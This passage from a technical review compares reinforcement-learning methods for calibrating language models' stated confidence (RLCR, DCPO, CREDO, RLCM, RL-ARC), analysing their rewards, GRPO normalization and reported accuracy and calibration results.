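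The left side is positive if the direction that raises accuracy also improves calibration and negative if the two conflict. On the right, $c$ is the average confidence and $R$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Ma and colleagues assume that the model is overconfident, so a further rise in confidence increases the loss and the derivative is positive. They also assume that its more confident responses are more often correct, so the covariance is positive. Under these assumptions, the whole expression is negative.

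Suppose a model gives a right answer with 90% confidence half the time and a wrong answer with 70% confidence the other half. Its average confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 50%. The model can lower its average confidence by giving the wrong answer more often.

But that would make calibration worse. If the wrong answer's share rises to 60%, average confidence falls to 78% and accuracy falls to 40%, so the gap grows from 30 points to 38. The derivation misses this because it treats accuracy as a fixed target, although accuracy changes with the model. When the loss depends only on the difference between confidence and accuracy, including that change gives

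$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(R) - \mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)\bigr]$$

This is never negative for an overconfident model, because $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1 and the covariance therefore can't exceed the variance. The calibration reward then no longer conflicts with accuracy.

The proposition also doesn't describe RLCR's penalty, which compares each response's confidence with that response's own outcome. In the example, the penalty is 0.01 for the right answer and 0.49 for the wrong one, so it favors the right answer, as the correctness reward does. Misplaced credit, as in the four-answer example, better explains RLCR's losses.

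### What GRPO's normalization adds

Bereket and Leskovec showed that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make a model overconfident even under a proper scoring rule. On their artificial data, the division also made the model worse at ranking events by probability, with an AUROC of 0.75 instead of 0.82. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out is a similar algorithm that compares each response with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It avoided the problem, with an ECE of 0.002 on the artificial data and 0.040 in the gene experiments.

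They used the logarithmic score, but RLCR's reward can have the same problem when all the responses in a group give the same answer. Suppose such answers are right 80% of the time, and the group's confidences are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Without dividing by the group's standard deviation, the expected advantages are −0.003, +0.007 and −0.003, which favors the accurate confidence, 0.8. With the division, they are −0.81, +0.17 and +0.64, which favors the overconfident 0.9.

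The division also makes misplaced credit worse. If four wrong answers have confidences of 0.88, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.92, the highest and lowest advantages without the division are +0.036 and −0.036, so the update barely changes the reasoning. With the division, they are about +1.4 and −1.4. Under a correctness reward, a right answer gets +1 when half the group is right. A difference of a few percentage points in stated confidence can therefore affect the reasoning more than a correct answer would.

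This might explain why Damani and colleagues, who left out the division, lost so little accuracy. Ma and colleagues, Fan and colleagues, and Wang, Zuo and colleagues include it in their formulas for GRPO. Wang and colleagues also include it, yet in their study RLCR gave slightly higher accuracy than a correctness reward. However, they used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that normally discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. If they kept that feature, they never trained on groups like the ones above. Training RLCR with and without the division, and with and without those groups, would test this explanation.

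### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues' remedy is Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO). The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reasoning and answer earn 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it isn't. The confidence $q$ earns its own reward:

$$R_c = -\left|\,q - \bigl(\lambda\,\bar{a} + (1-\lambda)\,a\bigr)\right|$$

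Here $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, $\bar{a}$ is the share of right answers in the group, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. If two of eight answers are right, the target is 0.625 for the right answers and 0.125 for the wrong ones. Including the group's accuracy makes the target less noisy, and including the individual outcome trains the model to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

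DCPO computes the advantages for the two rewards separately and masks the gradients, so each advantage applies only to its own tokens. With the four wrong answers, the reasoning tokens get an advantage of zero and only the confidence figures change. But the same weights produce both parts of the response, so an update to one can still affect the other.

On the five math sets, DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, while RLCR averaged 56.5% with an ECE of 0.139, so DCPO's advantage was mostly in accuracy. Its advantage over RLCR was also mostly in accuracy on three sets of programming problems, where DCPO averaged 51.5%, GRPO 51.4% and RLCR 48.2%. DCPO also matched GRPO's accuracy when Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B.

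They then removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Version of DCPO | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Group accuracy as the only target | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| Individual outcome as the only target | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| Without separating the two rewards | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| Without on-policy calibration training | 56.3% | 0.223 |

Combining the rewards lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled the ECE. This is the best evidence that sharing credit between the reasoning and the confidence is harmful. The combined version was also much worse calibrated than RLCR, so DCPO's confidence reward isn't better in itself.

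Ma and colleagues' theorem on calibration assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, but their reward uses absolute error, which isn't one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the target is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, stating 70% gives an expected error of 0.42 and stating 100% gives 0.30, so the model does best by overstating its confidence. Averaging the target with the group's accuracy reduces the overstatement. If that accuracy is also 70%, the target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one, and the model does best by stating 85%.

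This flaw seems to have done little harm in practice. The version trained only on individual outcomes should have been affected most, but its ECE was 0.138. About 120 training steps may be too few for a model to learn to exploit the reward.

Other studies have only partly reproduced DCPO's advantage over RLCR. In results averaged over three training runs, Fan and colleagues also found DCPO more accurate on mathematics (72.2% against 68.2%), but it was worse calibrated (ECE of 0.217 against 0.159). Wang and colleagues found DCPO slightly less accurate than RLCR (64.7% against 65.3%) but better calibrated (ECE of 0.122 against 0.145).

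### When stated confidence clusters on a few values

A calibration reward can only reinforce confidence figures that the model states. Wang and colleagues followed Qwen3-8B through RLCR training and found that ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. Throughout training, the model stated few distinct confidence values for each question, so it became less overconfident on average without getting better at recognizing its mistakes. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

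The gradient for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. Suppose a model answers some type of question correctly 40% of the time, and states its confidence as either 95% or 40%. If it states 40% in one response out of a hundred, the gradient toward that value is 0.003. If it states 40% in half its responses, the gradient is 0.076, about 25 times as large. The model that most needs to change its stated confidence can therefore be the slowest to change it.

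Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace the confidence stated in each response with the average of the model's success rate on the question and that response's own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). On a question the model gets right 40% of the time, right answers get 70% and wrong ones 20%. The model got many questions right every time or wrong every time, which made 61% of the targets exactly 0 or 1, so the researchers drew an equal number of responses for each target value. The model learns the confidence figures from all the responses but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

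| Training of Qwen3-8B | Math accuracy | Math ECE | Math AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Correctness reward | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
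| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Wang and colleagues also applied CalibSFT before four other calibration methods, including DCPO. It improved ECE and AUROC every time, and across all five methods, accuracy rose by an average of 1.2 points on mathematics and 1.5 points elsewhere. Fine-tuning alone produced much of the ECE improvement, but outside mathematics it made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, a problem that the reinforcement learning corrected.

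Fan and colleagues also found the clustering after DCPO, and they attribute it to having the model write its confidence as text. On programming problems, more than half of the DCPO model's answers shared its highest confidence value, so no confidence threshold can select only the top 30% of those answers.

With their method, CREDO, the model ends its response with a place for one of two reserved tokens, H for high and L for low. Its confidence is H's share of their combined probability:

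$$c = \frac{\pi_\theta(H)}{\pi_\theta(H)+\pi_\theta(L)}$$

If H has a probability of 0.6 and L has 0.2, the confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. This figure changes smoothly with the model's weights, so the researchers can train it directly by minimizing its squared distance from a target like DCPO's, without waiting for the model to happen to write a better number.

CREDO also uses confidence to set how much the model learns from each answer. Correct answers given with low confidence and wrong answers given with high confidence get more weight than answers where the confidence matched the result. The table compares the methods on mathematics, with one training run for each model size.

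| Method | 1.7B accuracy | 1.7B ECE | 4B accuracy | 4B ECE | 8B accuracy | 8B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.0% | 0.391 | 66.0% | 0.221 | 71.7% | 0.174 |
| RLCR | 49.4% | 0.145 | 66.3% | 0.186 | 68.2% | 0.167 |
| DCPO | 50.1% | 0.203 | 65.1% | 0.220 | 71.5% | 0.222 |
| CREDO | 51.4% | 0.115 | 68.9% | 0.116 | 75.3% | 0.094 |

CREDO was the most accurate and the best calibrated at every model size. Over three runs of the largest model, it had 372 possible confidence thresholds on mathematics, compared with 15 for RLCR and 22 for DCPO. Among each method's most confident 80% of answers, 96.2% were right for CREDO and 91.0% for RLCR.

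The gain in accuracy doesn't come from better calibration alone. Without the extra weight on surprising results, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 72.1%, close to GRPO's, while its ECE rose only to 0.122. Accuracy also fell to 70.9% when the model didn't write an analysis of its uncertainty. These are single runs, and GRPO's accuracy with the same seed was a point above its three-run average, so the exact contributions of the weighting and the analysis are uncertain.

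Fan and colleagues' most useful comparison may be with a simpler method, in which they trained a model with ordinary GRPO and added a separate output that learned to predict whether each answer was right, without influencing the answers. Its ECE was 0.106 and its AUROC 0.902, nearly as good as CREDO's 0.094 and 0.933. A developer can therefore get most of the calibration without putting accuracy at risk. Such predictors may be weaker on unfamiliar material, where Damani and colleagues' separate classifier did worse than RLCR.

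### Using confidence during the reasoning

The methods described so far evaluate confidence only at the end of a response. Wang, Zuo and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning with Confidence Margin (RLCM), also evaluates it during the chain of thought. They stop each chain of thought at several points and have the model answer immediately several times, to estimate how likely it is to be right from there. They also train a small network, called a probe, to predict that likelihood from the model's activations at the same points.

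The model then gets a bonus based on how much higher the probe's average confidence is at promising points, where at least half of the forced answers are right, than at the other points. If the probe's confidence averages 80% at the promising points and 30% at the others, the difference is 0.50. The researchers give the bonus a weight of 0.1, so it is small compared with the reward for the final answer, which is 1 or −1.

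Training started from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Over five math sets, RLCM averaged 61.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.091, while GRPO with a probe averaged 62.1% and 0.130. RLCR had an ECE of 0.189, but that is for stated confidence, so it can't be fairly compared with a probe's ECE.

A fairer test used a probe in every version and changed only the reward. On AIME 2024, a Brier penalty at the end of the response gave an ECE of 0.224, the same penalty at the intermediate points gave 0.064, and RLCM's margin reward gave 0.061. Accuracy was between 49.2% and 49.6% in all three cases. Nearly all of the improvement in ECE came from scoring confidence during the reasoning. The margin helped more on OlympiadBench, another set of math problems, where it lowered ECE from 0.100 to 0.068.

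RLCM may also preserve useful reasoning habits. On AIME 2025, the model corrected itself with phrases such as "wait" much less often after GRPO training, but nearly as often as before after RLCM training. Yoon and colleagues' experiments suggest that such backtracking helps keep confidence realistic.

*RL-ARC* addresses a related problem, which is that a model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning and learn to be confident in it. The model states one confidence in its reasoning, $c_r$, and another in its answer, $c_a$. The reward is RLCR's with an extra penalty:

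$$\Omega = \begin{cases}\lambda_{\mathrm{pos}}\,(c_a - c_r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \lambda_{\mathrm{neg}}\,c_r^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong}\end{cases}$$

The model loses reward if its answer is right but the two figures disagree, or if its answer is wrong but it expressed confidence in its reasoning.

On six math datasets, *RL-ARC* recovered most of the accuracy that Qwen2.5-7B lost under RLCR. Accuracy was 56.5% with *RL-ARC*, 54.8% with RLCR and 56.9% with a correctness reward, and ECE was 0.18, 0.22 and 0.40, respectively. R1-Distill-Llama-8B recovered only part of its loss, with accuracy of 56.7% under *RL-ARC*, 52.1% under RLCR and 59.5% under a correctness reward.

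The combined reward is no longer proper. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 40% confidence in the answer and 20% in the reasoning. Lowering confidence helps an overconfident model, which may explain some of the improvement in ECE, but it could make a well-calibrated model underconfident. The reward also doesn't measure whether the reasoning is sound, so the model's only feedback on its reasoning is whether the answer was right.

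### Correcting the decision token

When a model chooses from a fixed list, its decision token just copies the conclusion of its reasoning, so rewarding whole responses can't calibrate it. Yaldiz and colleagues therefore train the decision token with a supervised loss and apply GRPO to every other token. The target for the decision token is a probability of 1 for the chosen option if it was right, and an equal probability for every option if it was wrong.

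The equal probabilities are meant to keep the decision consistent with the reasoning. If training pushed the chosen option's probability below the others, the model might argue for one option and then pick another. The table shows averages over three sizes of Qwen3.

| Dataset | GRPO accuracy | GRPO ECE | Remedy accuracy | Remedy ECE | Supervised fine-tuning ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (used in training) | 79.8% | 0.19 | 78.4% | 0.13 | 0.07 |
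| OpenBookQA | 91.1% | 0.08 | 92.5% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| OpenAI Moderation (used in training) | 88.5% | 0.11 | 88.9% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| XSTest | 84.6% | 0.15 | 85.4% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The remedy lowered ECE on all four datasets and reduced accuracy only on CommonsenseQA. Most of that loss came from the 4-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy fell from 81.8% to 79.2%.

However, the targets are overconfident. With $K$ options and a probability $p$ of being right, the average target for the chosen option is $p + (1-p)/K$. When the choice is between "safe" and "unsafe", a model that is right 60% of the time learns to give its choice a probability of 80%. The error is smaller with more options. This bias may be one reason supervised fine-tuning, whose targets don't have it, remained better calibrated on both moderation datasets.

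### From small models to large ones

Every model in these comparisons has at most 14 billion parameters, and most belong to the Qwen family. Yaldiz and colleagues say that legal and computational limits kept them from testing other families or models above 8 billion parameters. The training was also short. Ma and colleagues trained for about 120 steps, with responses of at most 3,000 tokens, whereas DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps.

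The causes of the problem should carry over to larger models more reliably than its severity. GRPO gives the whole response the same advantage in a model of any size, and dividing by the standard deviation distorts confidence in the same way. Developers also tend to train stronger models on harder questions, so groups in which every answer is wrong won't disappear as models improve. Separating the rewards, or leaving out the division, is a sensible precaution for large models too.

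The size of the accuracy loss is much harder to predict. In Fan and colleagues' single runs, RLCR went from 3.4 points ahead of GRPO at 1.7 billion parameters to 3.5 points behind at 8 billion, and Ma and colleagues found a slightly larger loss at 14 billion than at 8 billion. But Wang and colleagues found no loss at 8 billion, so differences in training seem to matter at least as much as model size, and the trend may not continue in much larger models. Larger models may also start out better calibrated, as Kadavath and colleagues found for models without preference training, and their confidence would then need less correction.

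The ranking of the methods is the result least likely to hold for a model a hundred times larger, trained for months on many kinds of task. Researchers disagree about whether DCPO produces better calibration than RLCR even when they train the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same collection of math problems. Differences of a point or two between methods don't show which would work best in the larger model.
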